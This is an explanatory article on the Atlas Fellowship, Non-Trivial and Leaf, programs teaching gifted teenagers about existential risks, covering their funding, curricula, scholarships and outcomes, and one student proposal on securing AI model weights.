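# Existential-risk programs for teenagers since 2020: the Atlas Fellowship, Non-Trivial and Leaf

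## What these programs are and how they began

The Atlas Fellowship, Non-Trivial and Leaf are educational programs founded in 2021 and 2022. They introduce exceptionally able teenagers to threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and to other large problems such as global poverty. Atlas brought its students to Berkeley, California, for eleven days and at first gave each of them a $50,000 scholarship. It closed in November 2023. Non-Trivial and Leaf teach online and give much smaller awards. They now share one legal organisation, and both were still growing in autumn 2026. The programs' main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

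### The ideas behind them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Global catastrophic risks are the broader class of worldwide disasters. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Open Philanthropy filed its grants to these programs under global catastrophic risks.

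AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as working out how to train a system to do what its developers intend. The rest concerns laws, standards and agreements between countries.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. They compare problems by size, by how many people already work on them, and by how much one more person could achieve. Many also accept longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter morally and that protecting their prospects should be a priority now. To people who hold these views, existential risks look like a good area to work in, because the stakes are enormous and the field is small. The team behind Non-trivial wrote on its early website that plenty of clever people already work on a cure for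 cancer, but far fewer work on preventing an outbreak of a synthetic pathogen.

Rationality training means teaching people to weigh evidence, notice their own biases and make better decisions. It borrows from decision theory, behavioral economics and statistics. A typical lesson might use Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief, to show why someone who tests positive for a rare disease on a fairly accurate test may still be unlikely to have it. Rationality training and effective altruism are separate, but the same people often care about both, and they talk on two public sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Most announcements of these programs and most arguments about them appeared there.

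### Why donors looked to teenagers

By 2021, some grantmakers in effective altruism thought their main shortage was people. In *May-August 2021*, a grant report from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote that the fund had spent nearly all its money and that its managers had too little time. But they guessed that the bigger constraint was the supply of good project ideas and of people to found the projects. They thought large donors would probably provide the money.

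Much more funding became available a few months later. The FTX Future Fund (2022), a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year. Its staff particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and such projects would need people to run them.

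Universities were the obvious place to look for such people, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, already served students and graduates. The argument for starting earlier, in high school, is mostly about timing. The staff of Non-Trivial want to reach students before they make choices that rule out others, such as what to study at university. Jamie Harris, who took over Leaf in 2022, argues in Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* that teenagers are making those choices anyway, and that schools push clever students to get into a good university without helping them think about how to use their abilities. The founders of the Atlas Fellowship called the world's problems "bottlenecked on talent" and complained that much of the talent was stuck in high school, rowing to get into Harvard.

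In a public call for outreach projects, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for programs like these, aimed at young people who seemed "particularly promising". Its staff meant people suited to the kinds of work that could reduce global catastrophic risks, including doing research, rising to a senior post in an important institution, founding an organisation, communicating ideas and building a community of like-minded people.

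The delay is a difficulty for this reasoning. A sixteen-year-old is years away from a research job and may lose interest in the meantime, or might have found the field without help. Non-Trivial's staff acknowledged in December 2024, two years after their first fellowship, that this lag made the program's impact hard to assess.

### SPARC and ESPR

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) had taught this material to gifted teenagers since 2012. Davey (2018) interviewed its director, Yan Zhang, in *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders*. Zhang had founded SPARC with Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch and Anna Salamon, a group of AI researchers and safety advocates. Each summer they invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students for two weeks. Tuition, food and lodging were free, according to EA Forum's *Summer Program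 on Applied Rationality and Cognition*.

Most of the students had won mathematics or computing olympiads, and Zhang thought they seldom needed more mathematics. Zhang taught social skills instead, and sometimes led improvisational games. In 2016 and 2017 the instructors also held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk, including one called "Irresponsible Futurism", taught by Christiano. In 2017 they made half the classes optional, though students still attended them. They also set aside time for one-to-one conversations, because the founders thought that conversations after class often had more effect than the classes.

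Accounts differ on whether SPARC was meant to turn mathematicians into AI safety researchers. In a friendly interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Zhang told Davey that the staff exposed students to effective altruism but did not push them into it. A former student recalled in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches rationality, started SPARC to get mathematics students interested in effective altruism and AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), and that the aims widened later. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support, it said it was especially interested in the chance that students would come away more aware of effective altruism. These accounts can all be true, because teachers can leave students free to make up their own minds while funders hope for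 a particular result. The newer programs have worked under the same arrangement.

SPARC also inspired the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which Davey describes as explicitly focused on AI risk. SPARC itself has hardly grown. In 2026 its staff were raising money on the crowdfunding site Manifund, under the title *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, for a free ten-day program with roughly 30 students.

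### What changed after 2020

The first example in Open Philanthropy's call was a free two-week summer school in Oxford for promising high school students. Open Philanthropy suggested a structure like that of SPARC and ESPR, but with "a more explicitly longtermist focus".

The programs that followed were often more open about it. Leaf grew out of an October 2021 course on longtermism for British students aged 16 to 18. Two years later, Harris's *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf programmes* advertised a summer fellowship for exploring ambitious aims "like preventing human extinction". Atlas listed existential risks and advanced AI among the challenges its students would study, along with global poverty and the reform of economic institutions. The change was one of degree, however. SPARC had taught existential risk for years, and Non-Trivial's first course began with lessons on saving lives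 through donations and on why most attempts to help fail, and left emerging technologies for later.

Giving students cash was a sharper break from SPARC, which covered its students' costs. Atlas offered about 100 students $50,000 each on top of a free summer program. Non-Trivial's awards were much smaller. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* offered $500 to each fellow (a student accepted to the full program), plus a pool of prizes for the best projects.

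The new programs also recruited much more widely. Atlas took online applications from high school students across the world, and Non-Trivial received more than 35,000 applications in its first two years. Leaf, however, admitted only UK-based students until its winter 2026 cohort, for legal and logistical reasons. By Leaf's count, that cohort drew applicants from more than 90 countries.

### Timeline

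Two losses of funding shaped the years after 2021. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund ended with it. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, later stopped funding high school programs. SPARC was also affected and received an exit grant, a last grant that gives an organisation time to find other funders, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024). Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a letter from its co-founder Jonas Vollmer, gives Atlas's reasons for closing. EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* is a dated index of that program's announcements. A joint progress report by Non-Trivial and Leaf is the source for the most recent events.

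| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July–October 2021 | Alex Holness-Tofts organises the residential pilot that becomes Leaf; 16 students attend | Leaf |
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens | FTX Future Fund |
| April 2022 | Atlas's founders announce the program and its $50,000 scholarships | Atlas Fellowship |
| July 2022 | Non-Trivial launches as a free online course | EA Forum |
| Summer 2022 | Atlas runs five programs for 111 fellows from 18 countries | Atlas Fellowship |
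| August 2022 | Leaf holds its second residential, now under Harris | Leaf |
| January 2023 | Non-Trivial announces an eight-week online fellowship | McIntyre |
| March 2023 | Leaf teaches its first online courses | Leaf |
| April 2023 | Atlas recruits for its second year, with the scholarship cut to $10,000 | Atlas Fellowship |
| November 2023 | Atlas closes | Atlas Fellowship |
| Early 2024 | Leaf, having given up residentials, receives 1,563 applications for its online courses | Leaf |
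| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy makes its exit grant to SPARC | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2024 | Non-Trivial appeals for money after Good Ventures' withdrawal | Non-Trivial |
| July 2025 | Peter McIntyre, Non-Trivial's founder, advertises for a new chief executive | EA Forum |
| Winter 2026 | Leaf teaches its first fully international cohort | Leaf |
| Autumn 2026 | Non-Trivial now operates under Leaf's legal umbrella, with Carina Initiatives as a multi-year funder; the two plan to reach 1,600 students in their main programs over the next year | Non-Trivial and Leaf |

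### The main views

By early 2024 Atlas had closed and Leaf had moved online, so among these three programs the cheap online format had outlasted the expensive one. People who have followed the programs disagree about whether it deserved to, and about more basic questions.

Some would spend heavily on a few students because they expect a handful of exceptional people to account for much of the progress on these problems. Others, including Harris, would teach many students cheaply online because they think an online course can deliver a large part of the benefit at a small part of the cost. Critics of Atlas, some of whom wrote in a February 2023 EA Forum thread called *Atlas Fellowship*, say nobody should give teenagers sums like $50,000, however good the teaching is. The broadest objection is that a movement should not recruit teenagers at all, because they are too easily led.

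## The Atlas Fellowship: large scholarships and eleven days in Berkeley

On April 3, 2022, Sydney Von Arx, Ashley Lin and Jonas Vollmer announced the Atlas Fellowship. Vollmer had earlier run EA Funds, which includes the Infrastructure Fund. For a while the fellowship's working title was the Progress Fellowship, after progress studies, a loose field of research into why some societies become richer and more inventive than others.

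### The founders' case

The founders' complaint about able students stuck in high school was based on an idea from economics, the costly signal. This is evidence that is hard to fake because it takes effort or ability to produce. Four years of rowing practice at dawn, for example, is good evidence of an applicant's discipline. But those hours go into proving the discipline rather than using it, and if the other applicants row too, everyone has to row harder for the same number of places.

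The founders said these students lacked intellectual company, courage and resources, which Atlas offered to supply. Students could then start on something that mattered to them without worrying so much about money, deadlines or prestige. The founders hoped winners would choose goals that improved the world, but did not insist on it. Atlas also wrote on its website that it hoped fellows would discover important problems that its own staff had not understood.

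Teenagers plausibly waste time on signalling, but it is unclear whether $50,000 would stop them. A seventeen-year-old who wants to study at MIT still has to meet the university's admissions criteria, which the scholarship does not change. Atlas also prepared its fellows to apply to top universities rather than asking them to stop competing for places, using tutors who earned $200 to $300 an hour by one critic's account. This fits the founders' reasoning if good advice lets students finish their applications sooner and do something else, but less well if the tutoring adds to their work in the last year of school. The money was probably most useful after admission, to students who would otherwise have taken a part-time job or chosen a career for its salary because they had loans to repay.

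### What winners received in 2022

Atlas offered fellows the $50,000 scholarship, a place on the summer program with all travel and living costs paid, and help with university applications. Fellows could also apply to the Atlas Fund, a pool of $1 million for learning, experiments and projects. A separate version for students in India had about 20 places and a $12,000 scholarship. Atlas also planned to give $1,000 and five books to each of 500 finalists, who would not get a place on the program.

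The Atlas Fund could give grants quickly, and by 2023 it could also invest in fellows' start-ups through a partnership with the venture capital firm Metaplanet. It is hard to tell how much fellows used the fund. Intellispect, a site that reproduces American nonprofits' tax filings, has Atlas's description of four grants from 2023. One paid for tests of a digital system for recording school attendance, another for an educational platform for children in Indonesia, and a third for a network of air-quality sensors in India. These three look like projects fellows might have started, although Atlas did not name the people behind them. The fourth was general support for an organisation working on trustworthy AI.

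Atlas also paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it then chose as a fellow. A reader of the announcement worried that this would tempt people to write glowing references for mediocre candidates. The founders replied that nominations played no part in admissions and were only a way of spreading the word. The $500 was in effect an advertising fee, and because Atlas paid it only for successful candidates, people had a reason to think about which teenagers they told.

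### How a fellow could draw the money

Atlas staff put each $50,000 award, after tax, into a trust fund that they managed until the student turned 18. The student could then choose between two ways of withdrawing the money.

One option was to send Atlas a request each year, stating how much the student wanted and what it was for. Once the student had finished an undergraduate degree, Atlas would pay out whatever remained. The payments were spread out because of a problem known as scholarship displacement. Many American universities give grants according to what a family can afford, and they may reduce a grant when the student wins money elsewhere. If a student with a $30,000 university grant received a $50,000 prize in the first year, the university might cut much of that year's grant, and that part of the prize would help the university's budget instead of the student. A university has less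 reason to cut the grant of a student who draws small amounts for books or travel and takes the rest after graduating.

The other way was to take the whole sum at 18 as a single payment.

Atlas told students to treat the scholarship as professional development funding, which covered tuition, textbooks, technology, professional travel and living costs during an unpaid internship. A co-founder later said the money was for educational purposes only, which is narrower than the rules Atlas had published. Atlas paid the scholarship as a lump sum, and the published rules included no check on how students spent it.

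Most fellows seem to have left their scholarship money unspent. One fellow wrote in early 2023 that many had not touched it, some had spent a few thousand dollars and others had paid for a first semester of college. At the end of 2023, according to Intellispect, Atlas still owed $3.1 million in grants, most of it presumably scholarships. Atlas kept making payments after it closed. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, another summary of the tax filings, lists $688,100 in payments for 2024, equal to fewer than 14 full awards. All of it went to students who had requested money for approved academic or professional expenses.

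The founders had complained about how teenagers spend their time in high school, but because the money was held in trust, most fellows could not draw any of it until high school was nearly over. The promise of $50,000 might well make a sixteen-year-old bolder about what to study or which summer job to turn down, but it could not pay for a laboratory course that summer.

### The eleven days

Atlas scheduled four sessions for the summer of 2022, the first starting on June 12 and the last ending on August 25. It held them at Piedmont Commons, a residence next to the University of California, Berkeley, and ran a fifth near Oxford, England.

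The best description of the subjects comes from the following year, when the core classes covered epistemic rationality (how to form accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. The staff used "agency" to mean the habit of finding and pursuing your own solutions without waiting to be told to. Students could choose electives in machine learning, the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), game theory, ending poverty, climate change and mathematical puzzles.

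Much of the core teaching was about method. Students practised Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few guessed numbers. For example, if each person in a city of a million goes to the dentist twice a year, that makes two million visits. A dentist who sees ten patients a day for 200 days a year handles 2,000 visits, so the city needs about 1,000 dentists. The answer may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but it rules out both 50 and 50,000. The students also learned to "hug the query", a LessWrong phrase for seeking out the evidence that bears most directly on a question. For instance, someone who can check an argument step by step doesn't need to rely on the reputation of the person who made it.

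Atlas planned to make betting part of the whole program. Before the first session, staff of Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, wrote down what Atlas wanted from them. They had a handshake agreement for $15,000 to set up a private betting site for each group of 20 to 30 students. Atlas also planned to run its own currency, "clips", and forbid the use of dollars. Students would earn clips by solving puzzles and, mainly, by attending daily challenges where they worked on a real problem. They could carry clips as beads in a drawstring bag or send them electronically through a chat program, and instructors would exchange one form for the other. Prizes included a tungsten cube. Atlas took the idea from Jane Street, a trading firm whose staff habitually bet with each other.

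The third day had a class on prediction markets, followed by practice on questions about the camp itself, such as whether dinner would arrive on time. If the market probability is 50%, a share that pays 100 points for a punctual dinner costs about 50. A student who believes the chance is 70% should value the share at 70 points and expect to gain 20, on average, by buying it. A student who does not want to buy at that price probably does not really believe the chance is 70%. When several students buy, the price rises and comes to reflect what the whole group knows. Manifold's staff considered giving everyone 1,000 points and no more, so that anyone who lost them all through reckless betting would have to stop.

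An instructor who taught at three of the summer programs later described two other habits that the staff encouraged. The first was called "big if true". When students met a strange claim, such as one about nanotechnology or the decline of democracy, they asked how much it would matter if it were true before asking whether it was true. This kept conversations going that might otherwise have ended with somebody calling the idea silly. The second was to treat a theory as a frame, a way of looking at a question that students could use for a while and then set aside. A student might try the idea that political quarrels come from conflicting interests, then the idea that they come from honest mistakes, and see which explained more.

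The instructor liked both habits but had doubts about the first, because it can let the teacher decide when the class may start asking whether a claim is true. An instructor who already has a view on the claim ought to tell the students, or they may later feel tricked. The instructor also noticed that playing with an idea is different from deciding what it means for your own life, and that students needed to know which they were doing. This worry is fair for a short course, because in eleven days a group can easily get through many exciting possibilities and run out of time for the slower work of checking them.

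Several students from 2022 described the program on Atlas's website. Kushal, from India, had found arbitrages in prediction markets (prices so inconsistent that a trader can make a sure profit), which suggests that the betting plans went ahead. Kushal also remembered laser tag, board games and debates about everyone's wildest beliefs, and called the program "among the most valuable 10 days of my life". Laura, a 17-year-old from Canada, said she had never met so many smart and thoughtful high school students in one place, and expected to be more confident discussing opinions openly. Adelina, an olympiad medallist from Moldova, began to question beliefs she had taken for granted when she read the articles in the application. Jason, from Singapore, later helped write a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems. The proposal formed part of a report for the United Nations Office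 for Disaster Risk Reduction.

Atlas picked these accounts to attract applicants, so they show what the happiest students valued, not how a typical student felt. Kushal and Laura talked mostly about the other students, and none of the four mentioned the scholarship.

### The house in Berkeley

Atlas spent more on property in its second year. Its 2023 filing, as reproduced by Intellispect, lists $1.1 million for occupancy, about a quarter of its expenses. Atlas also received $363,915 in rent, up from $3,500 the year before, so it was evidently renting a building to other groups between programs.

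That building was probably a former sorority house ten minutes' walk from the campus. *Atlantis*, which Vollmer posted as Jonas_ (2023), advertised the house to event organisers in November 2023, the month Atlas closed. It had 38 bedrooms for up to 80 people, a commercial kitchen, a gym and whiteboards throughout. Hiring the whole house cost $5,500 a day plus a base fee of $7,000. Vollmer set the daily rate to cover the rent, improvements and upkeep if the house was in use about half the time. The notice did not name Atlas as the tenant, but the rental income and the timing both suggest that it was.

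### What changed in 2023

Atlas recruited again in April 2023, offering a scholarship one-fifth the size of the original. The table compares the two years, using figures from Atlas's announcements, website and tax filings. The 2022 figures on the finalists and the Indian version come from a critic of the program, who compiled them in February 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship for fellows | $50,000 | $10,000 |
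| Places | About 100, plus about 20 in the Indian version | Up to 100 |
| Separate Indian version | $12,000 scholarship | None advertised |
| Finalists | $1,000 and five books, for 500 students | $1,000 and one book, for up to 100 students (134 received awards) |
| Programs | Five of 11 days, four in Berkeley and one in England | Three of 9 to 11 days, all in Berkeley |
| Students per program | 8 to 31 | 21 to 35 |
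| AI in the program | Optional material on catastrophic risks | "Special focus" for the year, with electives on machine learning and AI risk |

Atlas gave no reason for the smaller scholarship, either in the April announcement or on its program page. Money was very likely part of the reason. The EA Forum's page *Atlas Fellowship* lists $5 million from Open Philanthropy and another $5 million from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022, but the Future Fund no longer existed by the time of the announcement. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, also titled *Atlas Fellowship*, has two later ones of $1.8 million and $2 million. Together, these two grants would not have covered 100 scholarships at $50,000 each, which would cost $5 million without travel. At $10,000 each, the scholarships cost $1 million.

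Criticism may have mattered too. In February 2023, two months before the announcement, a former SPARC student had publicly asked why Atlas needed to offer $50,000 if half as much would attract nearly the same applicants. The cut tested this, since Atlas was now trying to attract similar students with a much smaller prize, but Atlas did not publish a comparison of the students from before and after the cut.

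Atlas's accounts are consistent with the new amount. Scholarships for 99 fellows and 134 finalists would come to $1,124,000 at face value. Atlas's 2023 filing recorded $993,850 in grants to individuals in the United States and to people and organisations abroad. The recorded figure should be a little lower than face value because Atlas entered scholarships at their present value, counting a dollar due in several years as less than a dollar today.

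It is harder to say how much more time the students spent on AI. In 2022 the material on AI risk was optional, according to the description on Manifold's *Will an Atlas Fellow launch an AGI startup worth >$1 million*, a page where people bet on the fellows' later careers. In 2023 Atlas promised a special focus on AI and listed it first among the subjects for discussion, ahead of US-China relations. One of its sample questions was when a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Vollmer's announcement that year still listed machine learning and AI risk as electives, so a student could apparently have avoided most of the AI material.

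After fellows went home, they could join eight-week projects that other fellows set up with some help from the staff. In one, students modelled the spread of infectious diseases with a professor as mentor. In another, they studied deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, with a tutor. Fellows from both years also had a server for daily discussion, and Atlas continued to help them with university applications.

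By this time Atlas was also describing its purpose more carefully. Its staff wrote that they were inspired by effective altruism and the rationality community but saw Atlas as an experiment in going beyond both. Vollmer added that the program was meant to develop students' thinking and enterprise, not to change their career plans, and that Atlas did not select students for sharing its values.

### How many students took part

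Sources give three different totals for 2022. Atlas reported 111 on its website and in its 2023 announcement. Cause IQ, a directory of American nonprofits, lists 106 in its profile *Atlas Fellowship*, as does Impala; both took the figure from Atlas's Form 990, the yearly return that American charities file with the tax authority. Lumiere Education, a company that sells research programs to high school students, reports that Atlas selected 128 fellows from more than 7,000 applicants.

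Atlas's return for 2023 helps explain the highest figure. Atlas reported that 88 students came to its three programs but 99 fellows received scholarships, so at least 11 fellows took the award without attending. All fellows were invited but attendance was optional, according to Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program*, a listing that seems to copy Atlas's 2023 page with the dates wrongly changed to 2026. If the same thing happened in 2022, Atlas could have chosen 128 fellows and hosted about 20 fewer. Alternatively, the 128 may include the Indian version, which had about 20 places, and most of those students may not have traveled to Berkeley or Oxford. Lumiere Education does not give a source for the number, so choosing between these explanations is a guess.

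The difference between 111 and 106 is smaller but more puzzling, because Atlas used both numbers for students who took part in the same five programs. The tax authority received the return in November 2023, seven months after the announcement, so the staff may have corrected the count in between. A charity's officer signs the Form 990 under penalty of perjury, which is a reason to prefer 106 for attendance. The gap is under 5%, too small to make much difference to an estimate of the cost per place.

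## Non-Trivial and Leaf: online teaching with small awards

Atlas could take more students only by renting more rooms, buying more flights and hiring more instructors. Online teaching is easier to expand because writing a lesson takes the same work for fifty students as for five thousand, although feedback and weekly discussions still take a person's time. Peter McIntyre, who founded Non-Trivial, and Jamie Harris, who took over Leaf in 2022, both built their programs around this advantage.

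### The case for reaching many students cheaply

McIntyre wanted students to hear about effective altruism sooner than he had. He had spent seven years studying to be a doctor before he came across its ideas and decided that he could do more good outside medicine, according to the page for *How to (actually) change the world*, Non-Trivial's first course. In *Announcing Non-trivial* (2022), he also argued that for every person who wants to take an introductory course on effective altruism, many others have never heard of it and would be excited to learn. A short free lesson could reach some of them. In Non-Trivial's December 2024 appeal for money, he again emphasized scale, calling the programs "highly scalable and primarily funding constrained".

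After running a residential program, Harris set out in early 2023 to test whether online teaching could "achieve a large fraction of the value for a lower cost", and by May 2024 was convinced that it could. The latest online cohort had cost about £40 for each student who finished. In Leaf's review of its pilots, Harris predicted that by the end of 2024 Leaf would have persuaded more students bound for top universities to spend ten hours on how to do the most good than all the effective altruism groups at British universities combined. This prediction only concerns time spent, and ten hours of online study may be worth less than ten hours in a room with other students.

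The most obvious loss in teaching online is the company of other students. Atlas fellows who praised their summer talked mostly about the people they met. McIntyre acknowledged that Non-Trivial's first course had no community, which some people consider one of the best parts of a course on effective altruism. Non-Trivial later asked its fellows whether they expected to stay in touch with friends they had made. The average answer was 6.3 out of 10 in 2023 and 7.5 in 2024. Each was the lowest score Non-Trivial published that year.

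### Non-Trivial's first course

*How to (actually) change the world* opened in July 2022 as a set of free five- to ten-minute lessons with quizzes. One subject was expected value, the size of a result multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one in ten chance of helping 1,000 people is worth as much as helping 100 people for certain. Other lessons covered prejudice, decisions under uncertainty and the importance of choosing a career well. McIntyre saw the course as similar to 80,000 Hours' material, but shorter and simpler.

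EA Forum readers liked the idea but argued about the tone. One thought the bright drawings would put off anyone over about 15, and felt talked down to because the first quiz question was simple arithmetic. Another disliked the compulsory quizzes because they made it seem that the teachers knew better and were there to judge the student. A high school student disagreed, and found the lessons much easier to take in than the movement's usual introductory courses. McIntyre replied that the quizzes were by far the most popular feature among the users he had interviewed, but accepted that some early questions might be too easy.

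A reader who worked through several lessons had a more serious complaint. One exercise asked which of two people saves more lives, and the website marked the reader's answer wrong, although the reader thought the question had no right answer. The reader also felt that the course pushed students towards earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. Quizzes are a good way to check whether a student can multiply a probability by a payoff, but a bad way to teach questions on which thoughtful people disagree, which are common in a course about improving the world.

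### From lessons to projects

The fellowship that followed avoided this difficulty because students worked on a problem of their own. McIntyre opened it in the winter of 2022–23 to students aged 14 to 20 who were not yet at university. Each fellow received a $500 scholarship and spent eight weeks on a project in research, policy or entrepreneurship. Fellows competed for up to $30,000 in prizes, which depended on a project's progress and promise and on how well the students presented it. They did not need to know anything about effective altruism. A reader soon asked whether a program during the school year suited British and European students, whose university places often depend on very high grades. Later cohorts ran in the summer.

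In October 2023 Non-Trivial had a team of two. In *Two positions at Non-Trivial* (2023), a job advertisement, McIntyre planned to have room for 700 fellows a year by the end of 2024. Non-Trivial advertised 200 places for the summer of 2024, with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the philosopher Peter Singer as guest speakers. It accepted about 150 students, and 132 finished, compared with 161 the year before.

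Non-Trivial had by then lowered its target for the year to 350 fellows, but it missed that too because it canceled two of three planned cohorts to concentrate on hiring. It also missed its hiring targets, which fits poorly with McIntyre's claim, in the same document, that money was the main limit. Lessons can reach more students at almost no extra cost, but a fellowship with mentors needs staff, and Non-Trivial could not hire them fast enough.

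Non-Trivial's growth came from its lighter program, a course for applicants who had done well but had not won a fellowship. In 2024, 420 students finished it. Non-Trivial first called the course the Finalist Program and later renamed it the Research Foundations Program.

Non-Trivial's staff also changed what they taught. The October 2023 advertisement described a community working on the world's most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI". During 2024 the staff reviewed whether students were forming their own views, particularly about ideas from effective altruism. They rewrote the worksheets, added criticism of effective altruism to the curriculum and changed the prize rules so that judges would not favor any one kind of problem. For 2025 their main measure of success was whether students felt free to choose the problem they researched.

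Students now start with Research Foundations. Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, a listing for students, describes it as a four-week course. Students complete weekly worksheets on their values, compare and prioritize global problems, and draft a career plan. They also talk on Discord. The staff choose fellows from these students for the eight-week summer program, where each fellow has a mentor and can apply for a project grant of up to $1,000.

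The awards have become larger and fewer. In 2026 Non-Trivial no longer advertised a payment for every fellow, but three scholarships of $10,000 and smaller ones of at least $2,000 for other winners, whom it calls Research Scholars. It gave out $42,000 in these scholarships that summer, which would cover three awards of $10,000 and six of $2,000. The winners also get continued help with research, university and careers. According to Borderless, this stage was a separate 12-week program in 2025, in which students spent at least ten hours a week on a study with a leading researcher.

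Fellows present their work at a Demo Day, and outside experts help score it. Boucher's *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders* (2026), an invitation to that August's presentations, also offered eight awards for particular topics. The sponsors included Animal Charity Evaluators, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. The main prizes are meant to be neutral between topics, but these awards, though only $7,000 in total, give students some reason to pick AI, animals or biosecurity over, say, education.

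### One project from start to finish

Fellows in the summer program find a project, study the problem in depth, refine an idea, build a proof of concept, improve it over several rounds and show the result at Demo Day, according to Borderless's *Research Fellows Program*. In *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, one project from the summer of 2023, Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies proposed rules to stop people from stealing the most capable AI models.

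The students chose their topic from options supplied by Non-Trivial. They entered its AI Governance Grand Challenge, whose brief pointed them to a survey of experts and a list of 12 tentative ideas for American AI policy from Open Philanthropy, Non-Trivial's main funder. The fifth idea on the list was information security requirements, and the survey also covered security. The topic was a natural choice for Xavi Costafreda-Fu, who was already interested in cybersecurity.

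A trained AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are expensive to produce but easy to copy and send. Someone who steals them can retrain the model and remove its safety restraints. Costafreda-Fu and colleagues argued that the leading companies had good security by software industry standards, but not good enough to stop a patient, well-funded attacker such as a foreign government.

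They divided the danger into four types. An accident is a leak that nobody intended, and a system risk is a lasting leak caused by poor design. Insiders may misuse their legitimate access, and outsiders may break in to steal the model or tamper with its training data. The division is useful because each type needs its own defense. Stronger protection against break-ins, for example, does little to stop an employee who already has access.

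The students looked for solutions in industries that already face determined attackers, such as nuclear power and aviation. They borrowed two-party control, where no one can carry out a sensitive action alone, air-gapping, which means keeping a computer off every outside network, and programs for spotting insider threats. They suggested that companies might eventually need something like the American military's screening of people who work with nuclear weapons.

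They then asked who should enforce the rules. Governments can impose penalties but are slow. Private standards bodies move faster, but may depend on money from the companies they watch. Companies can start at once, but each can save money by doing less than its rivals. The students' answer was to start with the companies and hand over to the government later, in four stages:

1. By 2025, a survey and report for AI companies on why they need better security.
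2. By 2026, voluntary use of specific advanced practices at three or more companies.
3. By 2027, a voluntary commitment by the whole industry.
4. By 2030, requirements enforced by government.

This is strong work for high school students to do in eight weeks. The students limited the rules to the riskiest models to keep costs down, and planned a review every six months because attackers would adapt. They also admitted where their research was shallow, for instance on whether the American cybersecurity agency was good at inspections. The work has some weak spots, including two different deadlines for the second stage. The students suggested judging how tempting a company's model is by the company's market value, although Amazon's value depends far more on its shops and data centers than on its AI models. They also classed Inflection's chatbot Pi as narrow AI, which they had defined as a model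 trained for one task, although people could talk to Pi about almost anything.

The team submitted the proposal with a video presentation and a list of security practices, and won first prize in both the main competition and the Grand Challenge, $17,000 in all. By the following January, the details about companies and governments were out of date, as Costafreda-Fu wrote in *Winning Non-Trivial Project* (2024). The students had also dropped the survey of AI companies, the first stage of their plan, because they had too little free time. Costafreda-Fu still thought the later deadlines were useful.

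The survey was the one stage the students could have carried out themselves, and they dropped it within about five months of winning. This is not surprising, since they had gone back to school, but it suggests a limit to what an eight-week program can produce. Costafreda-Fu valued the fellowship for other reasons, including more confidence and a new plan to work on AI safety. The 12-week program that Non-Trivial ran in autumn 2025 would have suited a team like this, since it gave students a mentor and a timetable after the summer ended.

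Other fellows' projects have included a forecast for dengue fever, a way to detect plant diseases, a psychological scale for open-minded thinking and a model of where to put bunkers for survivors of a nuclear war.

### How Leaf moved online

Leaf at first resembled Atlas more than Non-Trivial. For the 2021 pilot, called Building a Better Future, Alex Holness-Tofts's team wrote to about 200 schools, received about 70 applications and accepted 16 students. Harris had expected about half of them to drop out, as often happens with free events, but all 16 came. After the 2022 residential, students seemed to have changed their views on which problems mattered most, but their longer-term engagement was disappointing. Harris also heard that some found the residential overwhelming.

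The 2023 residential, the Changemakers Fellowship, was the best test of the format. Three months after the program, Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel compared accepted students with applicants who had narrowly missed a place. The two groups should have been similar in ability and motivation, so any difference between them was more likely to come from the program. The accepted students showed some positive changes, but fewer than Harris had hoped for given the money and effort. Harris guessed that the 2023 program was only about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 one, and suspended residentials indefinitely.

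Harris wanted to use Leaf's first online courses, in March 2023, to compare teaching students how to choose a university degree with teaching them how to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Leaf's *Course curriculum* has lessons on choosing a degree, which cover what makes a career fulfilling, whether money buys happiness and the "five whys", a method of repeatedly asking "why?" to find the real reason for a choice. The degree courses affected which degrees students chose, but they appealed to applicants less than Harris had expected.

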